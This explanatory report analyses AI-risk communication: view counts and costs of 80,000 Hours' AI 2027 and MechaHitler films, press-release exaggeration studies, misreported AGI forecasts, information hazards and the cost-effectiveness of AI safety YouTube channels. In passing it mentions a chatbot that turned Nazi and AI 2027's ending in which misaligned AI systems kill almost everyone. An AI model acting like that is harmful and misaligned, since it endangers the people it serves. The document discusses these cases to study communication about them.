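| Title on YouTube | *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* |
| Production time | About 9 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
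| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch time | 1.4 million hours | 419,000 hours |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Stated cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Total cost divided by watch time | $0.11 | $0.42 |

The stated cost of $0.39 an hour for the MechaHitler film is slightly lower than the totals imply, since $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is about $0.42. Messinger may have used an earlier cost estimate, as a total of around $163,000 would give $0.39.

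Staff time makes up most of the total for both films. Messinger counted about 450 hours for the *AI 2027* film and assumed the same for MechaHitler without asking her colleagues again. Each total includes roughly $110,000 for those hours, or about $244 an hour. At $100 an hour, the *AI 2027* film would total $95,000, so it is worth checking how staff time was counted in each production before comparing their costs.

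The viewing figures for the MechaHitler film are also a little inconsistent. Its 419,000 hours and 2.7 million views work out at just over nine minutes a view, almost the same as for the *AI 2027* film. But the team was aiming for a length of 35 to 40 minutes, and 35% of that would be at least 12 minutes, so it is unclear whether viewers stayed longer than they did for *AI 2027*.

Much of the higher direct cost came from filming in the San Francisco Bay Area, travel and props. Messinger thinks the film did less well partly because it was less shareable and its story trailed off in the second half. It may also have done less well because it was the channel's second film and the channel was no longer a novelty.

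For its next film, the team went back to a story written by researchers. In *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced an adaptation of the fictional scenario in MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Floyd interviewed Nate Soares for five hours, and the film also includes a member of Congress and a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, who hold a range of views on the book. Steven Adler and Alex Lawsen were the technical advisers.

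The film came out on 10 March 2026, more than five months after MechaHitler. The team had avoided the holiday season and attempted something more ambitious. Messinger had written in December that averaging more than three months a film seemed bad to her, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. By March, Brooks was working full time, and the team planned for her, Floyd and an outside scriptwriter to work on three scripts in parallel. This is a sensible way to deal with a scripting bottleneck if the advisers have time to read three scripts.

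### Was it the topic?

Messinger lists more than a dozen possible reasons for the success of the *AI 2027* film, including the topic, the story, the cinematic look, the opening, Floyd's charm and a newsletter. She wrote the list after the film had succeeded, when almost any of its features could look like a cause, though some of the explanations can be checked against other figures.

The topic clearly helped. Messinger notes that a BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* did exceptionally well for the BBC, and that one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan was 8.1 times as successful as her average. Neither involved the 80,000 Hours team. Yoganathan's result is especially informative because the baseline is her own videos, so her skill as a presenter and her existing audience can't explain much of the increase. But it is only one video, and Messinger presumably mentioned it because it had done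 well.

The 80,000 Hours film exceeded its team's expectations by much more than eightfold. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Eight times the upper figure is 400,000, and the film had 8.9 million.

Other treatments of *AI 2027* also reached far fewer people, so an interesting topic evidently doesn't guarantee an audience. Patel had an established podcast and two of the scenario's contributors as guests, but the interview's 166,000 viewers were fewer than 2% of the film's eventual total. The interview's count covers only the first few weeks, and a long interview attracts a different audience from a dramatic film. In China, many posts about the scenario drew hardly any views or comments.

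The same team made the MechaHitler film on a different topic, and it still had 54 times as many views as the most the team had expected for its first film. So the team could reach millions of people without *AI 2027*. However, it had deliberately picked a news story that many people would recognise, involving one of the world's most famous men, so the film's success is weak evidence of how the team would do with a dull subject.

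The *AI 2027* film's three-month head start seems to explain little of the gap in views, because the ratio between the two films hardly changed between December and March. It was 3.3 to one in December, and when Messinger and Floyd wrote in March, the films had recently passed ten million and three million views.

The MechaHitler film started faster than the *AI 2027* film. In the comments on *The day Elon Musk’s AI became a Nazi*, a colleague reported 9,800 views in its first eleven and a half hours, compared with 7,000 for the *AI 2027* film over the same period. The *AI 2027* film must have pulled ahead later, and sharing was probably one reason. If the traffic percentages apply to views, about 356,000 of its views came from outside YouTube, compared with about 30,000 for MechaHitler. That difference accounts for only about a twentieth of the gap in total views, and YouTube's own recommendations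 probably account for much more.

80,000 Hours' newsletter, which has more than 500,000 subscribers, gave the *AI 2027* film a useful start. The organisation's article about the film, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), went to the newsletter first. Even if 500,000 subscribers had each watched once, they would have supplied less than 6% of the film's 8.9 million views. Their clicks may have had a larger indirect effect, because YouTube uses data from early viewers to predict who else might like a film. But Messinger observes that the click-through rate rose over time, which suggests that the viewers YouTube found were more interested than those from the newsletter.

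A celebrity's recommendation is another possible explanation the team could examine. Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. Messinger saw no obvious jump in views or subscriptions afterwards, although several people said they had subscribed because of Green.

The evidence that production quality helped is more mixed. Many commenters praised it, but people who comment on production quality are not typical viewers. The average viewer watched 29% of the *AI 2027* film, which is between the figures for two earlier 80,000 Hours videos, on AI (23%) and biosecurity (35%). If the cinematic style increased the film's reach, it probably did so more by getting people to click on the film and recommend it than by keeping them watching.

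The topic and the team seem most likely to have multiplied each other's effects. Yoganathan's video suggests that *AI 2027* could make a successful channel several times more successful, and the MechaHitler film suggests that this team could have found a large audience anyway. Neither comparison shows whether the team did well because of its mix of skills or because of how skilled its particular members were. A simple way to learn more would be to give Brooks and Floyd a subject that had done badly for other channels.

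### *Slaughterbots*

Researchers can also leave most of the storytelling to professionals. The 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* shows tiny armed drones carrying out assassinations and terrorist attacks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the original idea, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he had written a one-page outline and then happened to meet people who could produce it. The production company wrote and revised the script, and little of his outline survived. The scene in which a chief executive presents the weapon to an audience was entirely the company's idea. The institute provided the money once everybody had roughly agreed on the script.

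This is almost the reverse of *AI 2027*, where the forecasters spent more than a year on the content and a writer then made it more engaging. Russell's approach took much less of a researcher's time and suited a film with one fairly simple message, that people could soon build such weapons from existing technology. If the film had needed to explain a forecast with several uncertain steps, a page of notes would have left the scriptwriters to guess at most of them.

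The film also had a narrower purpose than the 80,000 Hours films. According to Common Dreams (2017), its makers wanted to raise support for a global ban on killer robots, and Russell and the institute screened it in Geneva at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. CHAI, Russell's research centre, reports in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017) that the film also got a great deal of press coverage, including in the *Guardian*.

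In its press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 70 million views for the original *Slaughterbots*. This is nearly eight times the December total for the *AI 2027* film, but the two numbers are not really comparable. *Slaughterbots* had been out for four years, and watching a short clip takes much less time than watching ten minutes of a YouTube documentary. The institute was also using the number to promote the sequel.

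The topic may again explain much of the film's reach. Viewers who see a drone chasing someone understand the danger at once, whereas a film about an AI system with the wrong goals has to explain what that means. The production company used this advantage well in the chief executive's sales pitch. Russell appears as himself near the end and tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation", because the technologies already exist. Viewers would have had less reason to believe an actor saying the same line.

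## Checking accuracy and risk before release

By the time a film or press release is nearly finished, the people who made it have seen it too often to notice what a newcomer would misunderstand. Somebody else has to check it. The makers of the *AI 2027* film asked technical advisers for approval shortly before release, but approval means little unless everyone knows what the advisers checked. A fuller review has six steps:

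1. Trace each factual claim to its source. Someone other than the writer should open the source and find the sentence or number that supports the claim.
2. Restore missing conditions, such as a probability, a date or the group a figure applies to.
3. Look at the title and images without the text, and write down what they imply. Change anything that the text denies.
4. Ask whether any true statement in the piece could help someone do harm.
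5. Record who approved which claims, and in which version.
6. Decide how to correct mistakes before anybody has found one.

The team should also check for harmful information at the outline stage. A draft film can attract hundreds of comments, so a dangerous detail may already have reached many people by the final edit.

### Where distortion enters

Much of the exaggeration in science news is already in universities' press releases, though scientists tend to blame journalists for it. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011 with the papers they described and 668 related news stories. They looked for three ways of going beyond the paper: giving more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, and applying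 results from animals or cells to people.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it when the press release had it | News stories with it when the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation turned into cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists add some exaggeration themselves, as the last column shows, but roughly seven in ten of the stories that overstated causation came from press releases that did the same. Of the 261 stories about correlational research, 92 came from such press releases. Based on the percentages in the table, about 75 of those 92 stories overstated causation, as did about 30 of the other 169. This doesn't prove that the journalists copied the mistake, since some papers' results may be easy for any reader to overstate.

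Having a researcher on the team is evidently not enough to prevent exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues point out that scientists usually help draft these press releases and approve them before they go out. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists said that their own press releases exaggerated.

In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims and animal research were similar, but exaggerated advice in the news was no longer associated with exaggerated advice in press releases. This may be because the method counted almost any new advice as exaggeration, including a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate when a study had linked it to a lower risk of disease.

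Communicators might be tempted to exaggerate a little if it reached more people. In all six comparisons in the two UK studies, exaggerated press releases were more likely to get into the news, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Exaggeration may increase reach a little, or universities may exaggerate most about research that was newsworthy anyway.

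*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a later trial in which researchers suggested changes to 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. They randomly chose some releases to receive wording that matched the strength of the evidence, some to receive an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, and some to receive both. The rest got only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

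News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had aimed to improve the press release's wording, compared with 52% when they hadn't. The trial had little chance of finding a bigger effect because press offices had already become more careful. Even without the researchers' suggestions, the main claim matched the evidence in 82% of press releases. With suggestions, it matched in 91%. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that overstatement fell after the 2014 study came out, though this may be a coincidence.

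Adams and colleagues also grouped the press releases by their final wording, which gives a clearer pattern but loses the benefit of randomisation. When a press release about an observational study made a suitably cautious main claim, 64% of news stories did too, compared with 34% when it didn't. But only 20% of stories mentioned a limitation on cause and effect when the press release included one. A writer who wants journalists to keep a condition should therefore put it in the claim itself, because they are much more likely to repeat "may raise the risk" than a separate sentence about limitations. Neither analysis found that careful wording reduced coverage.

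### The Future of Humanity Institute in the news

Existential risk research is easy to sensationalise. Sandberg lists tabloid headlines about the Future of Humanity Institute, including one from the *Sun*: "Robotic aliens are in hibernation and preparing for a dramatic return to our universe". It was based on a paper in which Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed that very advanced civilisations might do best to lie dormant for an immense time, which could explain why we see no sign of them. The headline presents the idea as fact and adds a threat. But the researchers had done little to discourage this, since they took their title, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's lines about a sleeping monster.

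Another *Sun* headline combined an AI that "controls our NUKES" with an Oxford professor's warning of a "greater risk than Covid-19". A research centre can't stop a sub-editor from writing this, but a reviewer can often guess which phrase will end up in the headline. A comparison between AI and a pandemic, for example, is likely to appear without the reasoning behind it.

A number can also lose its meaning in more respectable publications. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who worked on an Oxford research programme connected with the institute, analysed which jobs machines could do. Their work led to the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg calls "widely cited (and misunderstood)". He doesn't explain the misunderstanding, but readers could easily conclude that 47% of people will lose their jobs. A reviewer who traced the figure to its source would find that it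 covered the United States and concerned what machines might be able to do, not what employers would decide. An employer may keep a receptionist because customers like her, even if a machine could do the job.

### A date that outlasted a forecast

Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although it was only the year Kokotajlo thought most likely. His median estimate, the date by which he thought the chance was 50%, was already later.

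The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees a 75% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of that year.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give the history of the forecasters' median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is better than top human experts at practically every cognitive task.

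| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

At publication, Lifland's median was already four years later than the year in the title. Over the next nine months, both men pushed their medians back by roughly two to four years. Kokotajlo explained in November that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland revised his July forecast partly because of errors in the project's forecasting model. He told AXRP that Peter Johnson and a pseudonymous critic, titotal, had pointed out real problems with the model, though he rejected titotal's view that such forecasts have little value.

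The forecasts later moved the other way. AI Futures Project gave its April 2026 update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In its next update, the group reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again (AI Futures Project, 2026). In the AXRP interview, which used figures from before April, Lifland said Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

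The forecasters had stressed their uncertainty several times in the original scenario, but in January 2026 they had to publish a correction after articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* misreported their views. Some of the articles implied that they had been confident about 2027. Others compared their old most likely year with a newer median or similar estimate, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, but measuring from the middle of 2027, his old most likely year, to his new median gave about three and a half.

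Lifland and colleagues accept some of the blame, because they hadn't made their old medians or their new most likely year very prominent. They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. They also changed the website for their new model, which had displayed results based on Lifland's estimates. The site labelled them as Lifland's, but journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo, so it now shows results based on Kokotajlo's estimates by default. This works better than a larger label would have, because it changes what people look at first.

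The title is harder to fix, because most of the scenario's early visitors probably never read a blog post published nine months later. The film-makers avoided the problem by calling their YouTube film *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a title that won't look out of date in 2028.

### Complaints about the film

According to 80,000 Hours (2025), some YouTube commenters called the *AI 2027* film speculative or alarmist, and others disliked its framing of the United States against China. Some said that language models are just "prediction tools" and can't become superintelligent. In his critique, Matt Reardon complained mainly that the film didn't make an argument. He thought the MechaHitler film did better.

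The team mentions Reardon's complaint in its retrospective but doesn't answer it directly. It does say that it looks for stories it can attach technical points to, and that a story makes people want to keep watching. Lifland defended the scenario itself more fully on AXRP, saying that a concrete story feels more real than an abstract argument and helps readers say exactly what they think would or wouldn't happen.

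This is a good reason to tell a story, but it doesn't answer Reardon. A viewer who thinks language models only predict text needs a reason to believe they could do more, and watching one do more in a story doesn't provide it. A minute on the best evidence that they could do more might have helped with both complaints.

The charge of alarmism is harder to judge. Commenters made it about both films, despite their different subjects, so some viewers will probably make it about any film on the dangers of AI. 80,000 Hours reports that 97.3% of the ratings for the *AI 2027* film were likes, but this is weak evidence against the charge, because people can like a film that exaggerates and many who disliked it may have stopped watching without rating it. The team took some comfort from the fact that some viewers thought the MechaHitler film was too hard on Musk and others thought it was too soft.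 That suggests the film didn't take an obvious side, but not that it was accurate.

A reviewer could instead compare the impression a film leaves with its sources' own probability estimates. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems kill almost everyone. Lifland told AXRP that many of the scenario's authors had put the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would kill all humans close to 50%, and that his own estimate was lower. The authors wrote a second, happier ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. A viewer who remembers only the darker ending will still think the authors were surer than they were, and one spoken sentence in the film could correct this.

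### True information that could do harm

Spreading true information can also cause harm, and this risk is called an information hazard. The idea came from the Future of Humanity Institute. Its researchers later applied it to biotechnology, where the same knowledge can help people make medicines or weapons.

Suppose a biosecurity centre discovers that a safety check many laboratories rely on misses one kind of dangerous material. It wants a film that will persuade the government to improve the check. The scriptwriter knows that specific details make a story convincing, so she wants to name the material and show how somebody could get it past the check. A biologist sees at once that this would tell an attacker which weakness to exploit. The film can instead explain that the check has a gap and that the government could pay to close it, and the centre can give the details privately to the laboratories.

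The scriptwriter might miss the danger because she doesn't know what information an attacker lacks. She may also assume that anything in a published paper is safe to repeat. But if she combines facts from three obscure papers in one clear diagram, she may save an attacker weeks of work.

The biologist may also withhold too much because people may blame him if he approves something that later helps an attacker, but nobody will blame him for a film that was too vague to persuade anyone. Or he may treat a whole subject as off limits when only a few details are dangerous. David Manheim and Gregory Lewis compiled a list of past escapes of deadly pathogens from laboratories, which Sandberg says has helped inform policy. A nervous reviewer might have blocked it because of its subject, although knowing that an accident happened is very different from knowing how to cause one.

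Deciding alone is risky because one mistaken person can release information that everyone else would have held back. Sandberg and his colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. If five centres have the same dangerous finding, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will publish it. Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem. A harmless film has the same 41% chance of being blocked if five reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

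A small group that discusses each case will probably do better than either arrangement, provided its members don't all defer to the most senior person. The specialist should explain in general terms what the detail would newly allow a reader to do, and the communicator should explain what the audience would lose without it. If they still disagree, the centre can ask a biosecurity expert who isn't working on the film. They should discuss this privately, because a comment in a shared draft explaining why a sentence is dangerous may do more harm than the sentence itself.

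### Signing off and correcting mistakes

Scientists often approve press releases that exaggerate, so a general approval of the whole text isn't much of a safeguard. Ben Goldacre, a medical researcher who writes about bad science, proposed treating press releases as part of the scientific publication, with references and authors who are accountable for exaggerated claims. Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media’s exaggerated reporting of health findings* quotes his suggestion that journals publish letters about misleading press releases, as they do about papers.

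A centre can do something similar for a film by keeping a short entry for each important claim. For example:

> **Claim:** The lead forecaster thinks AGI could arrive in 2027.
> **Source:** The forecasters' published estimates, April 2025.
> **Condition to keep:** 2027 is his most likely year, but his median estimate is 2028.
> **Approval:** Approver's name, date and script version.
> **Check again:** When the forecasters publish an update.

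The last line matters most for forecasts, which can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake. Someone should be assigned to watch for updates after the rest of the team moves on to the next film.

The team should also decide in advance how serious an error in a published piece must be to need a visible correction. A misspelt name may need only a quiet fix, but a wrong probability needs a visible note with the date and the old figure, so that people who repeated it can tell what has changed. Lifland and colleagues put a note about the April update at the top of their January post, which helps anyone who arrives from an old link.

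A film is harder to correct than a webpage. YouTube doesn't let a channel replace a video at the same address, so the team would have to upload a new one and lose the audience the old one had built. The team can put a correction in the description, but few viewers will look there. If the mistake is serious, the team may have to cut the passage or take the film down.

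## Measuring reach against cost

After a film is released, its funders will want to know whether it was good value. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) made what they believe is the first public attempt to work this out for videos about AI safety, estimating how much viewing ten channels got for each dollar they cost.

Austin Chen is from Manifund, a platform that funds such projects, and Marcus Abramovitch helps choose its grants. They also published the post in Manifund's newsletter, where Chen explained that videos were among the platform's most popular projects and that it might support more of them. The ten channels include a solo presenter, several podcasts, a small film team and an animation studio, so the estimates are also the closest thing available to a comparison of different kinds of team.

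### The formula

A viewer-minute is one person watching one minute of a video. Abramovitch and Austin count the viewer-minutes, multiply them by three weights and divide by the cost:

> Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × alignment weight) ÷ cost

| Term | Meaning | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Views and length | How often people started the video, and how many minutes it lasts | Measured |
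| Share watched | The average fraction of the video that people watch | Measured if the creator supplies it, otherwise assumed to be 33% |
| Audience weight | How much the average viewer matters, if a random person counts as 1 | Judged, usually between 1 and 10 |
| Fidelity weight | How much a minute is worth compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video | Judged, from about 0.01 to 10 |
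| Alignment weight | How close the message is to the one the funder most wants to spread | Judged, from −1 to 1 |
| Cost | Spending plus the value of the makers' time, minus any revenue | Partly measured, partly judged |

Robert Miles, whose videos set the standard for fidelity, is one of the earliest and best-known YouTubers on AI safety.

Suppose a 20-minute film gets 200,000 views and people watch 30% of it on average. That makes 1.2 million viewer-minutes, or 50 per dollar if the film cost $24,000. A funder who assigns weights of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.8 for alignment multiplies this by 1.6 and gets 80 weighted viewer-minutes per dollar. Another funder, who weights the audience at 12 and agrees on the rest, gets 240.

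Fidelity here covers both how accurate the message is and how important it is, so an accurate film about a minor point could score lower than a rougher film about a central one. Alignment depends entirely on the funder. In Abramovitch and Austin's example, someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might value a call to pause AI half as much and give it a weight of 0.5. MIRI, which wants a halt, would presumably rank the two the other way round. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible would get −1, so every extra view would lower its score.

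The two 80,000 Hours films show how much viewer-minutes per dollar can vary for one team. The *AI 2027* film got 84 million viewer-minutes for about $160,000, or 525 per dollar before weighting, while the MechaHitler film got 144 per dollar. Together they averaged about 327. Before the second film came out, Chana Messinger warned in the comments on Abramovitch and Austin's post that people should expect "a lot of regression to the mean".

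Both did much better than simply buying attention. Abramovitch and Austin calculate that paying people the world's average income, about $6 an hour, to watch videos would yield 10 viewer-minutes a dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube would yield about 8, as would a Super Bowl advertisement, which costs $8 million for half a minute of 120 million people's time. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video.

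### How the ranking changes

Michael Dickens, a commenter on the post, re-ranked the ten channels by views per dollar and by two averages of views and minutes. Working backwards from his averages gives the approximate minutes per dollar that Abramovitch and Austin had for each channel before weighting.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar, before weighting (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
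| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 36 | 350 |
| AI Species | 35 | 350 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 240 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 170 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| The Inside View (YouTube) | 7 | 55 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 18 |

Trazzi's short clips rank first by views and last by minutes. They rank fifth on one of Dickens's averages, which gives views and minutes equal weight.

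The weights change the order again. Before weighting, The Inside View, which is also Trazzi's, leads Miles by 55 minutes a dollar to 32. The original ranking gave Miles an overall weight of 12 and The Inside View 0.2, which puts Miles ahead by about 380 to 11. Cognitive Revolution, a podcast with a weight of about 2.4, rises to roughly 580. Abramovitch and Austin say good channels generate something like 150 to 300 adjusted minutes a dollar, so either Miles and Cognitive Revolution are exceptional or the backward calculation is somewhat off.

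Most of Miles's high weight comes from his audience. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch had met most of them at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event popular with people interested in AI, so their answers are good evidence that Miles has influenced that circle but little evidence about his average viewer. Trazzi objected that people might think of Miles first simply because he started first.

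Abramovitch thinks 12 may be too low. He points out that the average American's share of national income is about seven times the world average, so an average American viewer might deserve a weight of 7. He admits income is a crude measure. It would rank a retired property developer above a penniless computer science student who might have a career in AI safety ahead of her.

### Small channels and a large studio

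Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, told Abramovitch that he had spent $100,000 on all his videos, and a year of his own time added another $100,000. Rational Animations, the studio that animated some of the Future of Humanity Institute's papers, reported spending $4,395,132. Judging by the table, Rational Animations spent about 22 times as much as Spartz and got about three times as many views, but fewer than a tenth as many minutes per dollar.

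Abramovitch and Austin's other results cast doubt on the idea that small channels built around one person are better value than studios. Chen notes that AI in Context spent more than $100,000 on its film, while other channels spent $10,000 to $20,000 a video, and it still came out at the top before weighting. Another commenter thought that Rational Animations also spent about $100,000 a video. If so, high production costs can't explain why Rational Animations did so much worse than AI in Context.

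The channels at the top also benefited from their topic. AI in Context had released only one major film when Abramovitch and Austin did their calculations, and it was about *AI 2027*. Spartz had also made a video about *AI 2027*. Rational Animations' figures cover its whole channel, including films on subjects such as colonising the universe.

Age can also raise or lower the number of minutes per dollar. An old channel has had more time to collect views, but it may have spent much of its money when fewer people cared about AI. A new film keeps gaining viewers after the spending stops. In September 2025, the *AI 2027* film had roughly 350 minutes per dollar, based on a cost estimate of $126,000. By December it had 525, even though 80,000 Hours had raised the estimate to $160,000 by valuing staff time more highly.

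Liron, the host of Doom Debates, complained that matching a channel's first-year costs to its first-year audience penalises anyone who invests in growth. Abramovitch replied that every creator would predict rapid growth for their own channel. Both points are valid, and a funder deciding whether to renew a grant can look at the channel's growth so far without accepting the creator's forecast.

Revenue affects the comparison too. Abramovitch and Austin put the cost of Cognitive Revolution at $750,000 over two years, then subtracted the $500,000 it had earned from sponsors and advertisements. Without the subtraction, its 240 minutes a dollar would fall to about 80. Subtracting revenue makes sense for a donor, who only has to cover the remaining $250,000, but the full cost is the better measure of how efficiently a team turns work into viewing.

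The list omits failures, as Jamie Harris pointed out in the comments. This probably biases the comparison in favor of small channels, because nobody asks for the budget of a presenter who quits after six months and 900 views. A studio with millions of dollars in grants will be listed however it performs. A fair comparison would include all the presenters who started when Spartz did.

Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film *Writing Doom* shows how easily a small production can look efficient. It had 507,000 views. A commenter assumed that people watched a third of it, which gives 4.6 million viewer-minutes. He used the $20,000 prize it had won as a stand-in for its cost and got 228 minutes per dollar. Trazzi also thinks the film cost less than $20,000, but says that counting Shepherd's time would probably raise the total. If her time was worth another $40,000, the figure would drop to 76 minutes per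 dollar.

The biggest gap in this comparison is that nobody recorded who was on each team. The estimates don't separate people with research training from people with media training, or show how much time each spent on a video. Miles can explain technical ideas himself, and Aric Floyd both researches and presents, so a small team may be just as mixed as a studio with thirty staff. Without data on the teams, the difference between 350 and 30 minutes per dollar can't be attributed to their mix of skills.

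Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* already draws on these estimates, citing a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes a dollar in its pitch for a three-month programme for twenty new communicators. But that figure describes existing channels. Abramovitch and Austin warn that they calculated averages, while a funder needs to know what the next dollar will achieve. Most of the twenty fellows will presumably start with far fewer followers than Miles or Spartz, and some of their channels will probably fail.

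### Corrections from the creators

Trazzi wrote the most detailed criticism of the data. He said that his TikTok clips had earned 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. According to him, the estimate of viewing time was about ten times too low, and the cost should have been $8,000 instead of $24,000 because he had worked for only four weeks under a grant of $2,000 a week.

Abramovitch and Austin welcomed corrections to the data, but Abramovitch insisted on his cost figure. Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, so Abramovitch counted 13 weeks at the same rate of $2,000 a week, or $26,000. He had also counted the other creators' unpaid time, since otherwise creators could look efficient by not paying themselves. Trazzi later agreed that Abramovitch could use $26,000 and put the total viewing time at 4.15 million minutes, or about 160 minutes per dollar.

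Both 18 and 389 seem to be unweighted, although Trazzi described them as quality-adjusted. At a cost of $8,000, 389 minutes per dollar is about 3.1 million minutes, which is close to the total he later reported. If 389 already included the original weight of 0.1, people would have had to watch his clips for 31 million minutes. The agreed figure of 160 falls to 16 with that weight, but stays the same with the weight of 1 that Trazzi thinks his clips deserve. The disagreement about the weight therefore matters as much as the tenfold error in viewing time.

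Trazzi argued for higher weights on both of his channels. On TikTok, 88% of his viewers were over 25 and more than half lived in rich countries. He also pointed out that Cognitive Revolution had republished one of his YouTube interviews, yet had a weight 12 times that of The Inside View. He proposed raising The Inside View's weight from 0.2 to 2.7. Neel Nanda, another commenter, agreed that 0.2 was too low but doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much of what they see. Trazzi then halved his own fidelity score for the clips. Abramovitch still thought that clips from other people's podcasts were a poor way to get a message across.

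Creators know things about their audiences that outsiders don't, but they also have an interest in the result. A funder could ask several people to score a sample of videos without telling them what each channel cost or who had applied for money.

Trazzi also found that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to the institute's entire channel, and that about 12 million of them came from three films about killer robots and nuclear war. He counted about one million for the podcast itself. If the estimated cost of $500,000 covers only the podcast, it got about two views per dollar, not 35. If the estimate is meant to cover the whole channel, it probably leaves out much of what the films cost. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel and said he was still waiting for the institute's own numbers.

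Abramovitch and Austin may have overestimated viewing time for long podcasts. They assumed that viewers watch 33% of a video when its creator didn't supply data. Viewers watched an average of 12% of Trazzi's most popular podcasts, and about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his. A two-hour podcast with 30,000 views would have almost 1.2 million viewer-minutes at 33%, but only 432,000 at 12%. Abramovitch had started to work out separate rates for different lengths, but stopped because creators were sending him real data.

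Advertising causes a different problem, because a channel can buy views from people who have little interest in the subject. Trazzi suggests checking the ratio of likes to views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he considers at least 20 times too low for a video whose viewers found it without advertising. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* reports ratios of about 4% and 5.7% for the two 80,000 Hours films. Abramovitch replied that the cost already includes advertising. This is true, but the formula still gives the same audience weight to someone who chose a video and someone who saw it as an advertisement before another one. Chen accepted that viewers who come from advertisements are usually less engaged.

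Miles had even larger corrections to his own entry. Abramovitch and Austin had estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million, based on $100,000 a year for ten years. Miles looked up his channel's statistics and found 46.4 million minutes. His videos for Computerphile, a separate YouTube channel about computer science, added an estimated 97.3 million. He thought that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. His result before weighting depends on which figures one accepts:

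| Cost | Miles's own channel | Including Computerphile |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 46 minutes a dollar | 144 minutes a dollar |
| $300,000 | 155 minutes a dollar | 479 minutes a dollar |

Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles gave up to make videos. They treated Trazzi the same way, so the top row is probably fairer. But the right-hand column leaves out whatever Computerphile spent on filming and editing. Another commenter noted that some of Miles's grants had paid for other projects, so his videos would have cost less than $300,000 in cash. With an audience weight of 12, the range runs from about 550 to 5,700 adjusted minutes a dollar, so Miles could be anywhere from comparable with Cognitive Revolution to ten times better.

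### Minutes or actions?

Viewer-minutes may be the wrong measure even if the data are perfect. One commenter compared counting them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out, when donors care about how many people avoid malaria.

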